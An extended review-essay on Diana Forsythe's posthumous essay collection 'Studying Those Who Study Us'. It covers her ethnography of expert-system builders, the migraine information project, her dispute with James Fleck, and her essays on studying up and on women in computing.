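# Diana Forsythe's "Studying Those Who Study Us": the essays, their editing and their reception

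## What the book gathers and how its editor framed it

Diana Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001) collects twelve essays about the people who built artificial intelligence and medical software in American laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s. Forsythe (1947–1997), an American cultural anthropologist, wrote eleven of them. The other is a response from a critic, the technology scholar James Fleck. David J. Hess, an anthropologist of science, edited the collection and wrote its introduction, and Stanford University Press published it after Forsythe's death.

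Forsythe's method was ethnography, which combines long observation of a group in its own setting with interviews and analysis of what the group takes for granted. Anthropologists had developed it largely in villages and other small communities, and few had used it in a computing laboratory when Forsythe began. According to AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a reader's summary of the book, anthropologists had traditionally held more power than the people they studied and had stood apart from them. Forsythe, by contrast, had less power than her subjects in the laboratory and worked among them as a colleague. Anthropologists use the term "studying up" for research among people who have at least as much power as the researcher.

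### From Orkney to the laboratory

Forsythe's father, George, founded the computer science department at Stanford University, and her mother, Alexandra, was also a pioneer of the field, according to Western Friend's *Diana Forsythe*, a memorial from the Quaker meeting in Palo Alto, California, where Forsythe worshipped. Forsythe chose the social sciences instead, taking a first degree in anthropology and sociology at Swarthmore College in 1969 and a doctorate in cultural anthropology and social demography at Cornell in 1974. She then did postdoctoral work in Cologne, Aberdeen, Oxford and Bielefeld. She studied German identity and people who moved from cities to the Orkney Islands, off the north coast of Scotland.

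She returned to Stanford in 1986 as a visiting scholar in anthropology, and the next year took a fellowship in the Knowledge Systems Laboratory of the department her father had founded. When Bruce Buchanan's AI group moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1988, Forsythe went with it. She stayed for six years, with posts in both computer science and anthropology, so the people who built the software were both her research subjects and her co-workers.

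In July 1994 Forsythe returned to California, where she joined the medical anthropology program at the University of California, San Francisco, as an adjunct associate professor. She also held visiting posts at Stanford and began an oral history of women in computer science there, using her mother's career as an example. Much of her work by then concerned medical informatics, the field that designs and studies computer systems for health care. On August 14, 1997, she was crossing the Sadlerochit River in northern Alaska with a group of hikers when she lost her footing and drowned. She was 49.

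### Expert systems and the people who built them

Most of the AI systems that Forsythe watched being built were expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules meant to capture a human specialist's knowledge. In *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, Fox explained that such programs were distinguished by the ideal of writing knowledge out explicitly as facts, rules and other symbols, where programmers had traditionally put it into numbers and algorithms. An early example was Dendral, a project that chemists and computer scientists at Stanford started in 1965 to identify molecules from mass spectrometry readings, using rules about how molecules break apart. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry* traces the project to NASA's plans for exploring Mars. By the 1980s researchers were building expert systems mainly for medicine and industry, and the work had become known as knowledge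 engineering, which IEEE's *Knowledge Engineering* defines as representing human expertise in a form that computers can reason with.

The person who did this was the knowledge engineer. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper for a course at MIT on the history of computing, describes knowledge engineers as usually graduate students, who sat face to face with a specialist and slowly turned complicated inferences into simple, mechanical rules. An invented example shows the step. Suppose a neurologist, asked how she recognizes migraine, answers that a throbbing pain on one side of the head, made worse by light, usually means migraine, though often she can tell from the way the patient comes into the room. The knowledge engineer might write:

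```
IF   the pain is on one side of the head
AND  the pain throbs
AND  light makes the pain worse
THEN migraine is likely (0.7)
```

The number stands in for the word "usually". A second part of the program, the inference engine, compares the rule with a patient's record. If all three conditions hold, it adds "migraine is likely" to the record, which may satisfy a condition in another rule, perhaps one about treatment. A large system chained hundreds of small rules together in this way. The knowledge engineer tested the rules on sample cases, showed the specialist where they went wrong, and revised them.

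The program omits the remark about how the patient comes into the room. The neurologist could not say what she sees, so the knowledge engineer had no condition to write. Knowledge that people use but do not or cannot put into words is called tacit knowledge, and its loss between the interview and the program is one of Forsythe's main subjects.

Forsythe was well placed to notice it because her own work was so similar to the work she was studying. Ethnographers also ask people what they know, but they are trained to watch those people at work too and compare what they say with what they do. Roy reports, from Forsythe's account, that the knowledge engineers did not generally do this.

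In the book, Forsythe also explains why users resisted many of these systems even when they performed very well technically. Hussain, Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of qualitative research in JAMIA*, summarize her explanation that designers kept their distance from the places where people would use the software, relied on general beliefs about clinical work, and accepted only formal knowledge as a basis for building systems.

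### The making of the volume

Hess had edited Forsythe before, when he and Linda Layne edited the 1992 volume of the annual *Knowledge and Society*, where the essay that is now chapter 1 first appeared. In 1998 he wrote Forsythe's obituary for the journal *Social Studies of Science* with Gary Downey, Lucy Suchman, David Hakken and Leigh Star. AcaWiki describes the book as a collective effort in which colleagues led by Hess gathered and edited her published and unpublished work, but it does not name them. His co-authors on the obituary are plausible candidates, but the library record of the 2001 edition credits the editing and the introduction to Hess alone.

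The hardback of Forsythe's essays came out in 2001 in Stanford's Writing Science series, and the paperback followed on July 1, 2002. Forsythe wrote every chapter listed in the table of contents except the fourth, Fleck's *Knowing Engineers?*, which responds to the third.

| | Chapter | Pages | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blaming the User in Medical Informatics | 15 | *Knowledge and Society*, 1992 |
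| 2 | The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence | 19 | *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 1993 |
| 3 | Engineering Knowledge | 24 | *Social Studies of Science*, 1993 |
| 4 | Knowing Engineers? (James Fleck) | 7 | *Social Studies of Science*, 1994 |
| 5 | STS (Re)constructs Anthropology | 9 | *Social Studies of Science*, 1994 |
| 6 | Artificial Intelligence Invents Itself | 18 | None known before 2001 |
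| 7 | New Bottles, Old Wine | 26 | *Medical Anthropology Quarterly*, 1996 |
| 8 | Ethics and Politics of Studying Up in Technoscience | 13 | *Anthropology of Work Review*, 1999 |
| 9 | Studying Those Who Study Us | 14 | None known before 2001 |
| 10 | "It's Just a Matter of Common Sense" | 17 | *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, 1999 |
| 11 | Disappearing Women in the Social World of Computing | 20 | None known before 2001 |
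| 12 | George and Sandra's Daughter, Robert's Girl | 14 | None known before 2001 |

An appendix of about four pages lists Forsythe's other publications.

Only five of Forsythe's eleven chapters were in print when she died. The other six take up 96 of her 189 pages. Two of them appeared in journals in 1999, before the book, but Forsythe could not have read the proofs of either. Anyone who wants to quote her closely can compare the text with an earlier printed version, except in chapters 6, 9, 11 and 12. For those four, most readers will only ever have the 2001 text, and they could not tell an editor's corrections from Forsythe's own wording.

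### Hess's frame

Hess's introduction fills sixteen pages, and an editor's note of at most three pages follows it. The introduction opens with a summary of the whole book, which AcaWiki's contributor found brief and cogent enough that another was unnecessary. In an endorsement that the publisher prints with the paperback, the historian of computing Paul Edwards credits Hess with "selecting, ordering, and introducing the essays" and calls the job outstanding. Endorsements are meant to sell books, so the praise counts for little, but this one does indicate who chose the essays and their order.

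The chapters are arranged by both date and subject. Apart from the four that had not been printed before, they run in order of publication from 1992 to 1999, as the table shows. Chapters 1 to 3 are about how system builders think of users, work and knowledge. Then come the exchange with Fleck, two studies of AI and medical software (chapters 6 and 7), three essays on the position of the ethnographer, and finally two on women in computing and on Forsythe's own family. Read in order, the chapters form a sort of intellectual biography, in which Forsythe starts with other people's assumptions and ends with her own place among them.

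The book reprints Fleck's seven-page critique in full, which collections of one scholar's essays seldom do. Without it, readers would not have seen what Forsythe was replying to in chapter 5. Including it makes the dispute central to the book. The dispute was partly about disciplines, as the title of Forsythe's reply shows. "STS" there means science and technology studies, the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and she was answering as an anthropologist. Hess's subtitle for the book, *An Anthropologist in the World of Artificial Intelligence*, also identifies her as one.

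The arrangement can also mislead readers into thinking that Fleck's criticism drove Forsythe to the work in the later chapters, an assumption AcaWiki's contributor calls forgivable. Little in her career supports it. The migraine project behind chapter 7 belonged to her years in Pittsburgh, and she left Pittsburgh in the same year that Fleck's response was printed. Her interest in women in computing had an obvious source in her mother. Some of the later chapters did come after Fleck's response, but that alone doesn't show that he prompted them.

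### What the selection leaves in the background

The publisher describes the essays in Forsythe's *Studying Those Who Study Us* as "developing variations" on a few questions. What do the designers of expert systems assume about users and about knowledge? How should people interact with computers, and how do they actually interact with them? Why do computing firms hire anthropologists, and what do the anthropologists find there? How do engineering laboratories maintain unequal power between men and women?

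The questions fit the essays, but the seven of Forsythe's chapters that had appeared before 2001 were scattered over six publications with different readerships, including sociologists of science, medical anthropologists and designers of software for group work. A subscriber to any one of these would have seen only one or two of her papers, each on a particular laboratory or program. Collected in one book, the papers support each other. A claim about knowledge engineers in chapter 3 looks stronger when something similar turns up in a migraine project, and the reader starts to see a general argument about how technical people decide what counts as knowledge and as work. The support is less independent than it looks, though, because Forsythe made all the observations herself, many of them among the same circle of colleagues.

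The framing also emphasizes AI more than the chapter titles do. Only three chapters (2, 3 and 6) have "artificial intelligence" in their titles, and three others (1, 7 and 9) are, by their titles, about medical computing. The medical chapters include the title essay, subtitled "Medical Informatics Appropriates Ethnography". The publisher's description in the library record of the 2001 edition calls Forsythe "a leading anthropologist of science and technology", and the version that accompanies the paperback adds "work, and especially of the field of artificial intelligence". The catalogue of the Musée du quai Branly in Paris lists the book more broadly, under medical anthropology and feminist anthropology as well as artificial intelligence.

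Forsythe's work from before 1986 has no chapter in the book, and a reader who wants to follow it up has to start from the appendix. Western Friend credits her with three books, none of them about computers. *Escape to Fulfillment* (1974) and a second book, from 1982, are about people who left cities for small island communities, and *The Rural Community and the Small School* followed in 1983. It also counts nearly three dozen articles, chapters and other publications, of which the five essays in print by 1997 are a small part. Hess knew about her European research, since the obituary he co-wrote covers it. Leaving it out obscures some of the continuity in her work. The phrase "collective identity and boundary maintenance", from the subtitle of chapter 6, would fit a study of Germans, or of islanders and newcomers in Orkney, just as well.

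Forsythe also published with the people she studied, in the same years and laboratories that produced the essays. In 1989 she and Buchanan wrote an article for an engineering journal on the pitfalls of knowledge acquisition and how to avoid them, and in 1991 she co-authored a study in a medical journal of the questions physicians ask during clinical teaching. *An Anthropologist's Viewpoint*, her three-page commentary on putting nursing vocabularies into computer systems, appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 1998, after her death. None of these is among the book's twelve chapters, so someone who knows Forsythe only from the book will think of her mainly as a critic of system builders, though some of them knew her as a co-author who told them how to build systems better.

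## What the essays say about the people who built AI systems

Five of the chapters (1, 2, 3, 6 and 7) are about system builders. Read together, they make one argument:

1. The people who built expert systems held beliefs about work and knowledge that they did not examine.
2. Because of those beliefs, they gathered knowledge by interviewing specialists, usually one per system, and seldom watched anyone at work.
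3. Their programs therefore lacked much of what specialists and users know.
4. In real workplaces the programs failed or seemed beside the point, and people did not use them.
5. The builders blamed technical limits or the users, so they had no reason to go back to the beliefs in step 1.

The last step makes the argument much stronger because it explains how capable people could go on making the same mistake for years. Forsythe could watch the builders at work and hear how they explained their failures, but the "therefore" in step 3 and all of step 4 are mostly inference.

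Forsythe did the fieldwork in academic laboratories, first at Stanford from the late 1980s and then in Pittsburgh until 1994, by taking part in daily life and interviewing her colleagues. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) introduced engineers to the Stanford research, which was called the anthropological study of knowledge elicitation. It gave examples of pitfalls the two had observed when knowledge engineers questioned specialists, some in interviewing technique and others in the engineers' whole approach. Buchanan led the AI group that Forsythe later followed to Pittsburgh, so a prominent builder of AI systems shared this criticism.

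### What counted as work

In chapter 2, Forsythe compares what the builders did all day with what they called their work. They counted writing programs and solving technical problems, but mostly not the meetings, messages, planning and upkeep that filled much of the day, though no laboratory could have run without these tasks. Forsythe calls leaving such things out of an account or a system "deletion" and describes the builders' deletions as systematic.

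She then argues that they treated the specialists' work in the same way. A neurologist who describes her job to a knowledge engineer will leave out the phone calls to the pharmacy and the word with a nurse about how a patient seemed that morning. The engineer leaves out the same kinds of things when he describes his own job, and he doesn't notice the gap. He then deletes more of the neurologist's work by keeping only the parts that he can write as rules.

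Builders knew that something was wrong with their systems' results. They said the systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that a program could perform well inside its narrow subject and fail abruptly just outside it. Suppose a man fell off a ladder two hours ago and now has a throbbing pain on one side of his head that light makes worse. He meets all three conditions of the invented migraine rule from the previous section, so a program using that rule concludes that migraine is likely. Even a receptionist would have asked about his bruise, but the program doesn't consider injuries because a neurologist interviewed about migraine wouldn't think to mention them.

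Some people inside the field also urged caution. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the unrealistic expectations of the time with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

The builders saw the cliff as a purely technical problem, which suggests technical remedies such as more rules or a better way of representing knowledge. Forsythe thought it also had nontechnical causes, including the builders' own tacit assumptions. The two explanations are compatible. A rule about falls would fix the ladder case, but someone has to notice the rule is missing, and an engineer who only interviews neurologists may never notice.

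Her evidence for the link is that the same people left the same sorts of things out of accounts of their own work and out of the specialists' expertise, and their programs then failed where one would expect such gaps to matter. This makes the link plausible, but testing it would require building two versions of a program, one from interviews alone and one from interviews and observation, and counting the failures of each. Forsythe claimed only to "suggest" the connection. Whoever wrote the library-database abstract of *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) dropped that hedge and wrote that the systems fail "because of the incomplete representations of expert knowledge".

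### What counted as knowledge

Chapter 3 is about the builders' idea of knowledge. On pages 463 and 464 of the journal version, Forsythe sets it against the idea usual among social scientists, and Roy divides the comparison into seven contrasts. (Roy's reference list swaps the labels of two works by Forsythe, so the page numbers seem to belong to chapter 1.)

| | Knowledge engineers | Social scientists |
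|---|---|---|
| Defining knowledge | Easy, almost obvious | Very hard |
| Having it | An expert has it and a novice lacks it | It depends on situation and culture |
| Reasoning | Follows formal rules | Depends on social and cultural factors |
| Where knowledge is | In the expert's mind | Largely in the cultural, social and organizational order |
| Tacit knowledge | Ignored | Crucial |
| How to find out | Interviews | Observation at work, checked against what people say |
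| How far it applies | Everywhere | Locally |

The engineers believed that knowledge sits in the expert's mind, can be put into words and applies everywhere. Together, these beliefs imply that one competent specialist is as good a source as twenty. Roy reports that most systems did rely on a single expert, and that the builders took that person's knowledge to represent the whole field.

Suppose, for example, that the neurologist works at a referral clinic, where family doctors have already ruled out sinus trouble in most of the patients she sees. Her remark that a certain kind of pain "usually means migraine" is true of those patients but would be wrong more often at a walk-in clinic. She may not realize that her rule depends on where she works, and the easiest way to find out would be to hear a colleague from a walk-in clinic disagree. Testing the program wouldn't reveal the problem if the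 specialist who supplied its rules also judges its answers, because the program could agree with her on every case and still mislead people at other clinics.

*What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a later paper on how machine-learning researchers define expertise, highlights two beliefs that Forsythe found among the builders, that knowledge consists of rules and that it applies in any context. It also cites her for the idea, behind much work of this kind, that knowledge is a discrete thing that one can extract from a person and put into a machine.

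Forsythe based the engineers' column on years of observation and interviews, but she inferred some of the beliefs in it from how the engineers worked. Few engineers would have said that all useful knowledge is in one person's head, and there are other reasons to work as if it were. Specialists' time is expensive, and a graduate student with a deadline may interview one neurologist because only one agreed to take part. Roy suspects that the rule-based tools narrowed the engineers' idea of knowledge, which would reverse cause and effect in Forsythe's account, and Fleck disputed her description of the engineers in print. The social scientists' column gives the view of Forsythe's own profession, and she did no fieldwork among social scientists to establish it.

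### Where the field ended

Chapter 6 is about how AI researchers marked off their field. Its subtitle includes "boundary maintenance", a term anthropologists use, often about ethnic groups, for how members keep themselves distinct from outsiders. AI had been a named field only since the 1950s, and its members still had to settle who and what belonged to it. Knowledge engineers could point to one difference from ordinary programming, which was the ideal Fox described of writing knowledge out explicitly.

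The distinction between technical matters and everything else has more to do with the failures in step 4. Forsythe and Buchanan (1992) noted in *Nontechnical problems in knowledge engineering* that people generally saw building these systems as a technical process. Other kinds of problem also arose, and technically trained staff could find them harder to recognize. If a program fails because the engineer never saw the ward where nurses would use it, and nobody in the laboratory studies the ward, the failure will look like a bug.

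### The migraine system

The Pittsburgh migraine project is the fullest example, because Forsythe was the team's anthropologist and later, in chapter 7, its critic. The builders also published the design in detail in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995), with Forsythe as third author. They wrote that they wanted patients to get more information without taking up more of their doctors' time, and cited a study of 21 medical conversations in which doctors asked 91% of the 771 questions.

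In the planned system, the patient would answer questions on a computer before the appointment, and the doctor would get a printed summary. Afterward the doctor or a nurse would enter the diagnosis and prescription. The patient would then return to the computer, read an information sheet written for her case, and click on words in it to ask for more information.

To learn what the sheet should contain, the fieldworkers spent 70 hours watching doctors and patients at seven neurology sites in the Pittsburgh area. They observed 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and taped 36 of the visits. They also interviewed 12 migraine sufferers outside the clinic for about an hour each. From this they drew up a list of 166 things that sufferers wanted to know.

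The designers had expected patients to know little about migraine and to want textbook facts about its physiology and the drugs for it. Neurologists agreed with them on both points. Both were wrong. Patients knew a great deal from experience, and textbook facts came at the bottom of their concerns, which the team ranked roughly like this:

1. Is it something serious, such as a stroke or a brain tumor?
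2. How does it fit with what I know about my body and my life?
3. What will I have to do about it, and how will it affect my days?
4. Why is it happening to me?
5. What is a migraine anyway, and how does my drug work?

Patients tended not to ask their doctors the first question directly. Several said in interviews that although they had obviously survived every attack so far, they still feared during a bad one that it would kill them. This is the most direct support for step 3 in the five essays. Specialists had answered confidently about their own patients, and the team discovered the mistake only by watching visits and talking to the patients separately.

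Because of the fieldwork, the team gave up its plan for a conventional tutoring program and had the sheet address the fear of tumors and strokes for every patient, whether or not she had mentioned it. A sample sheet, made from the transcript of a real visit by a woman the team called Camphor, opens with her diagnosis and matches her symptoms to it. It then brings up brain tumors and strokes, tells her "Do not worry", and points out that her physical examination was normal.

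In chapter 7, Forsythe asks how values and expectations come to be embedded in technology. Her title, *New Bottles, Old Wine*, reflects her conclusion that the team had set out to serve patients but built the doctors' view of migraine into the program.

The published design gives her a good deal of support. The fieldwork had just shown that migraine sufferers have a kind of knowledge that neurologists lack. The team put sufferers' questions into the program's menus, and the fieldwork helped shape the form of its explanations. But the team took the medical facts in the answers from its own medical expert, textbooks and literature for patients, going back to what Buchanan and colleagues call "traditional knowledge acquisition techniques".

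The doctors' view also affected how the program composed its text. It worked from goals, such as making the patient believe that the diagnosis is migraine. For each goal it looked up a stored strategy. The strategy for defending the diagnosis had four parts:

- list the typical symptoms of migraine;
- remind the patient which of these she had reported;
- mention any less typical symptoms she had reported that also occur in migraine;
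- add that migraine is often hereditary.

All four support the diagnosis, and the strategy doesn't account for a symptom that doesn't fit. The same paper notes that no laboratory test can tell migraine from several other kinds of headache, and it quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks on how often doctors misdiagnose migraine. A patient who asked whether she would have migraine all her life was asking for a prognosis, but the designers had classed the question as a worry to soothe, and the program filed it under a goal named ALLEVIATE-FEARS.

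A kinder reading is that the fieldwork had called for reassurance, because patients most feared having something worse than migraine. The doctors' assumptions fit a patient's interests if her diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, the program would give her more reasons to trust it.

In a test of the prototype with 16 volunteers, three of whom also saw a neurologist, all 16 said they would recommend the explanation program to a friend, and 15 had learned something from it. Nine thought it would help them manage their headaches better, but half had found something in it confusing or inappropriate. An interviewer sat beside the volunteers as they worked, which may have made them polite, and the team did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Still, nobody rejected the system. The project is good evidence that designers' assumptions can get into a program even when an anthropologist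 is on the team, but it does not support the claim that users will then refuse the program.

### Unused systems

In chapter 1, Forsythe objects to how designers explained low "user acceptance", a well-known problem in medical informatics. If a program had done well in tests and doctors still didn't use it, the doctors seemed to the designers to be at fault, perhaps because they were set in their ways or nervous about computers. A designer who believed that the program already contained the relevant knowledge had few other explanations to consider.

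Forsythe wrote of the designers that it was "little wonder that these scientists produce systems that users do not want to use", in a passage that Hussain and colleagues use as an epigraph. She blamed the designers' distance from users and their trust in formal knowledge alone. That distance also made them unlikely to meet anything that contradicted their beliefs.

Forsythe had seen how the designers worked, but fieldwork in their laboratories can't establish that their habits were the reason doctors didn't use the programs. Testing that would require following finished programs into clinics and comparing those whose designers had studied the users with those whose designers hadn't. In the 1995 migraine paper, Forsythe and the rest of the team wrote more cautiously that such habits "may contribute" to low acceptance, which fits the evidence better.

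Later writers on health technology give some support to a similarly weakened form of the claim. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst (2011), in *Studying technology use as social practice*, hold that the failures of health technology are "partly attributable" to assumptions in health informatics research, especially the idea that a technology has a fixed effect, which researchers can measure in one place and reproduce in another. That idea is close to the engineers' belief that knowledge applies everywhere.

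*Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 14 articles on programs that advise doctors, points to more immediate causes. Doctors objected that the programs interfered with their workflow, interrupted them too much and were inefficient, and they doubted whether the advice was valid. Designers who had never watched a clinic at work could be expected to build programs that interfered with workflow, but doctors might doubt the advice however carefully the designers had studied them. The review also found that users with better computer skills accepted the programs more readily, so the designers who blamed the users were not entirely wrong.

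## The dispute with James Fleck and the essays on ethnography, power and gender

The essays on system builders depend on one anthropologist's account of what her colleagues took for granted. The remaining seven chapters (4, 5 and 8 to 12) concern who is in a position to give such an account and how her place in the laboratory affects it.

### The exchange with Fleck

AcaWiki's contributor found the exchange between Fleck and Forsythe over chapter 3 "particularly illuminating" because Forsythe comes across as an "unabashedly critical scholar". The summary does not describe Fleck's objections or Forsythe's answers, so readers can't judge from it who had the better argument.

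Hess deserves credit for printing a critic, but the choice of participants is odd. Fleck and Forsythe both study technology from the social side, and Forsythe has the last word. No knowledge engineer has a chapter, although the debate is about knowledge engineers' beliefs.

The papers Buchanan wrote with Forsythe, which are not in the book, are the closest thing to a contribution from the engineers. A reader can accept the criticisms in those papers without accepting chapter 3's much broader account of what engineers thought knowledge was.

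Chapter 3 also has a difficulty that doesn't depend on Fleck's case. If an engineer had objected that he never believed all the relevant knowledge was in one expert's head, Forsythe could have answered that he held the belief tacitly, and that people are poor judges of their own tacit beliefs. She might have been right, but if she can always give that answer, nothing an engineer says about himself can count against her.

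Her claim therefore has to rest on what engineers did, such as whether they relied on one specialist even when a second was willing and easy to consult.

### Studying people who can answer back

Chapter 8 is about the ethics and politics of studying up. Almost forty years after the anthropologist Laura Nader called on colleagues to study the powerful, Edwards found that such research still made up only a small fraction of ethnography. Most discussions of fieldwork ethics still assumed that the anthropologist had more power than the people she studied.

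Forsythe's career illustrates why that assumption matters. She needed a fellowship and then a job to get into the laboratories, and the people she studied had influence over both. A laboratory head who disliked her findings could have ended the fieldwork by letting her appointment lapse, without having to dispute the findings.

Power differences within a laboratory also complicate consent. The head of a laboratory can agree to let an ethnographer in, but a graduate student who needs the head's recommendation may not feel free to refuse. The ethnographer has less power than the head and possibly more than the student, so "studying up" describes only some of her relationships there.

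Ethnographers commonly invent names to keep their subjects anonymous, but this gives little protection when the subjects publish. Anyone who had read the 1995 design paper on the migraine system knew who had built it, and could work out whom Forsythe was criticizing in her 1996 essay on the project. Her colleagues could also read the essay and reply in print, which the villagers in older ethnographies could seldom do.

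Forsythe published chapters 1, 2 and 3 in 1992 and 1993, while she was still working in Pittsburgh. This counts against the idea that her dependence on the laboratory silenced her, though it doesn't rule out that she saw things she decided not to publish.

Researchers in hospitals have similar trouble. Kaplan, Lau and colleagues listed the researcher's legitimacy, gaining entry and presenting results among the issues to discuss on a conference panel at which Forsythe was to speak. Later, *Studying Up* brought the anthropologists' debate into research on the fairness of algorithms. It argues that the assumptions behind data analysis too often go unexamined, partly because researchers judge fairness with a narrow set of computational and legal methods.

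### Do-it-yourself ethnography

Chapters 9 and 10 are about what happened when system builders took up Forsythe's method. This at first seemed to be what she had been asking for, since designers who had relied on interviews were now going out to watch people work.

In *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, the article that became chapter 10, Forsythe (1999) writes that anthropologists had been using ethnography to help design and evaluate software since the 1970s. Computer scientists and engineers at first considered this experimental. Once ethnography had become an established skill in design, companies and research laboratories hired anthropologists, and more and more people without their training began to borrow the techniques. In the panel abstract, Kaplan and colleagues describe Forsythe's nine years of research in laboratories where "well-known medical informatics developers turned ethnographers".

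Forsythe thought that much of what they produced was likely to be "superficial and unreliable". She attributed this to six misconceptions that she had met among scientists, and the title quotes the attitude she was up against, that ethnography is only common sense. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ethnography looks easy, since it seems to consist of watching and talking.
2. People without training tend to leave out parts of the research that anthropologists think important.
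3. They leave out the same sorts of things again and again.
4. So those parts of the work are probably invisible to people who haven't learned to do it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Carelessness could explain why untrained observers made all sorts of different mistakes, but a consistent pattern of mistakes calls for a common cause.

In a hypothetical case, a knowledge engineer spends a day at a neurologist's clinic, writing down the questions she asks and what she types into the record. He doesn't write down that she stops in the corridor to ask the nurse how the next patient seemed, because he takes it for a chat between appointments. An anthropologist would want to know why the neurologist asks the nurse, whether she does it for every patient, and what happens when the nurse is away.

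The engineer relied on common sense in judging that the chat didn't matter. If chapter 2 is right about how builders define work, the easy remedy of sending them to the clinic won't be enough to fix the failures described in the earlier essays, because they will apply the same definition there.

Ghostweather's *Invisible Work, a Short Essay* (2005) notes the irony in Forsythe's complaint that ethnographers' work had become invisible, since ethnographers had done a great deal to uncover other people's invisible work. The blog's author saw the same problem in user interviews and usability tests.

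Short deadlines are another possible common cause. Design teams tend to have them, and the long stay in the field and the slow analysis of notes are the obvious things to cut. A team that knew what it was skipping would produce the same pattern as a team that didn't. A study could distinguish the two explanations by giving untrained observers several months in a clinic and trained anthropologists a week, then comparing what each group missed. Forsythe's evidence came from real examples in her own decade of experience in design, not from a comparison of this kind.

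She also had an interest in the outcome, since she earned her living as an anthropologist in software laboratories and so had reason to say that the job requires an anthropologist. Chapter 6 describes how AI researchers maintained the boundary of their field, and chapter 10 can be read as doing something similar for anthropology. She may still be right about the quality of the work, but her interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

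Computer scientists also made a case for using ethnography. Simonsen and Kensing (1998), writing from a computer science department in Denmark, responded to an article by Gail Bader and James Nyce about the culture of developers. In their commentary, *Make Room for Ethnography in Design!*, they pointed out that several design communities had been applying ethnography for some years. These communities included both academics and practitioners, and they cared about the usability of computer systems.

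Sharrock and Hughes (2023) support those who borrow ethnography for system design. They write that ethnography in this field was never a specifically sociological pursuit, and that the differences between its varieties are "largely immaterial to system design". Designers need a more adequate, often more detailed, picture of the setting they are designing for, and the disputes between schools of ethnography matter mainly to the disciplines that have them.

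This weakens any claim that the work has to be anthropology in particular. It doesn't show that an untrained observer will do, because Sharrock and Hughes are comparing kinds of ethnography. A bad ethnography of any kind could still give designers an inadequate picture. The disagreement is actually about how much detail design needs.

Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst describe how hospital staff make small local adjustments when records or colleagues' views don't agree, so that the patient's care goes fairly smoothly. They say that the design of one computerized system for entering doctors' orders left out this critical element, and that its introduction was associated with an increase in deaths. The association doesn't prove that the missing adjustments caused any deaths. But such adjustments are easy to mistake for untidiness, so the example supports Forsythe's demand for skilled observers.

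The migraine project showed that training has limits too. A team can learn from good fieldwork what it has overlooked, but someone still needs the authority to change the design.

### Women in the laboratory

Forsythe presented "Disappearing Women in the Social World of Computing" to the American Anthropological Association in 1994, and it became chapter 11 of the book. In it, she examines how laboratories went on producing unequal power between men and women. According to the publisher's description, she analyzed the laboratory as a "fictive kin group" that reproduces the inequality.

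Fictive kin are people who treat each other as family without being related by birth or marriage. The term suits academic laboratories, where a senior scientist trains students, helps them start their careers and takes pride in them afterward. Scientists also talk about their academic parents and grandparents.

If members of a laboratory also fall into family roles, those roles may carry expectations about men and women. Suppose a woman programmer settles quarrels, looks after new students and remembers that a visitor needs a desk. In a family, people often see such things as part of someone's character rather than as labor. The laboratory benefits from what she does, but her colleagues count only the code when they decide who contributed to the system.

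This would repeat the deletion described in chapter 2, and it would disadvantage a particular group of people. Anyone who did more of the uncounted tasks would seem to have done less work. A woman could therefore be in the laboratory every day and still be left out of its members' account of what happened there.

The kinship idea explains how inequality could continue without anyone intending it. But simpler explanations are possible, such as how few women the laboratories hired or how few held senior posts. Family-like ties could also help a woman if a senior colleague treated her as an heir. One test would be whether women did worse in close-knit laboratories than in more impersonal ones.

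### The daughter of two computer scientists

Chapter 12 is titled "George and Sandra's Daughter, Robert's Girl: Doing Ethnographic Research in My Parents' Field". George and Sandra are Forsythe's parents, George and Alexandra Forsythe. It is less clear who Robert is. Given the argument about fictive kin, he may have been a senior man in a laboratory, and the title would then pair her family by birth with her family at work, but this is conjecture. Whoever he was, the title identifies a woman with a doctorate and a career by the people she belonged to.

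Forsythe had seen the subject of chapter 11 up close in her parents' lives. Both entered the doctoral program in mathematics at Brown University. George completed his degree and later served as president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. Alexandra was an exceptional student but could not continue at Brown. She later co-wrote *Computer Science: A First Course* (1969), one of the earliest computer science textbooks.

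Forsythe's father had died in 1972 and her mother in 1980, years before she began her fieldwork. People in the department would still have known the family name, and she had grown up among computer scientists.

Forsythe's name probably made it easier for her to gain access, and perhaps to be forgiven for awkward questions. Her childhood must have helped her follow what people were talking about. Several years as a colleague let her see daily routines that a visiting interviewer would have missed.

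Forsythe's closeness to computing may also have made her overlook things. If a doctor can miss half of a clinic's work because it seems like common sense, Forsythe could have missed things about computer scientists, whom she had heard talk since she was a child. Her years of research in Germany and Orkney gave her some protection, because she had practice at being a stranger. On gender, the risk was the opposite. Having seen her parents' careers diverge, she might have been quick to notice how a laboratory treated women, but also quick to see the same story in a laboratory where something else was going on.

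Forsythe dealt with her family's connection to computing by writing about it. Ethnographers call this reflexivity, meaning that the researcher analyzes her own position too. It lets readers judge where her sympathies may have affected her conclusions, but it can't replace a second observer. An ethnographer with no family in computing, working in the same laboratories, could have shown how much of what Forsythe saw depended on who she was.

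## How readers received and used the book

### Early praise

The publisher's page for Forsythe's book quotes two reviews, both from periodicals that librarians consult when deciding what to buy. The reviewer for *Choice* called Forsythe "a fine anthropologist and a sensitive, skilled ethnographer", recommended the collection to every library without reservation, and expected it to interest anyone concerned with how people produce software and how teams behave. The reviewer for *Science Books and Film* found it thought-provoking and said it offered insight into the tacit assumptions of AI and "current anthropology". The mention of anthropology is a little surprising for a book mostly about engineers, but the reviewer may have been thinking of the reply to Fleck or the essays on fieldwork.

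The publisher chose these lines and cut something from the middle of the *Choice* quotation. Publishers seldom quote complaints, so either reviewer may have had complaints that were left out. The lines are also not evidence of what specialists in anthropology, STS or the history of computing thought, or of a consensus about the book.

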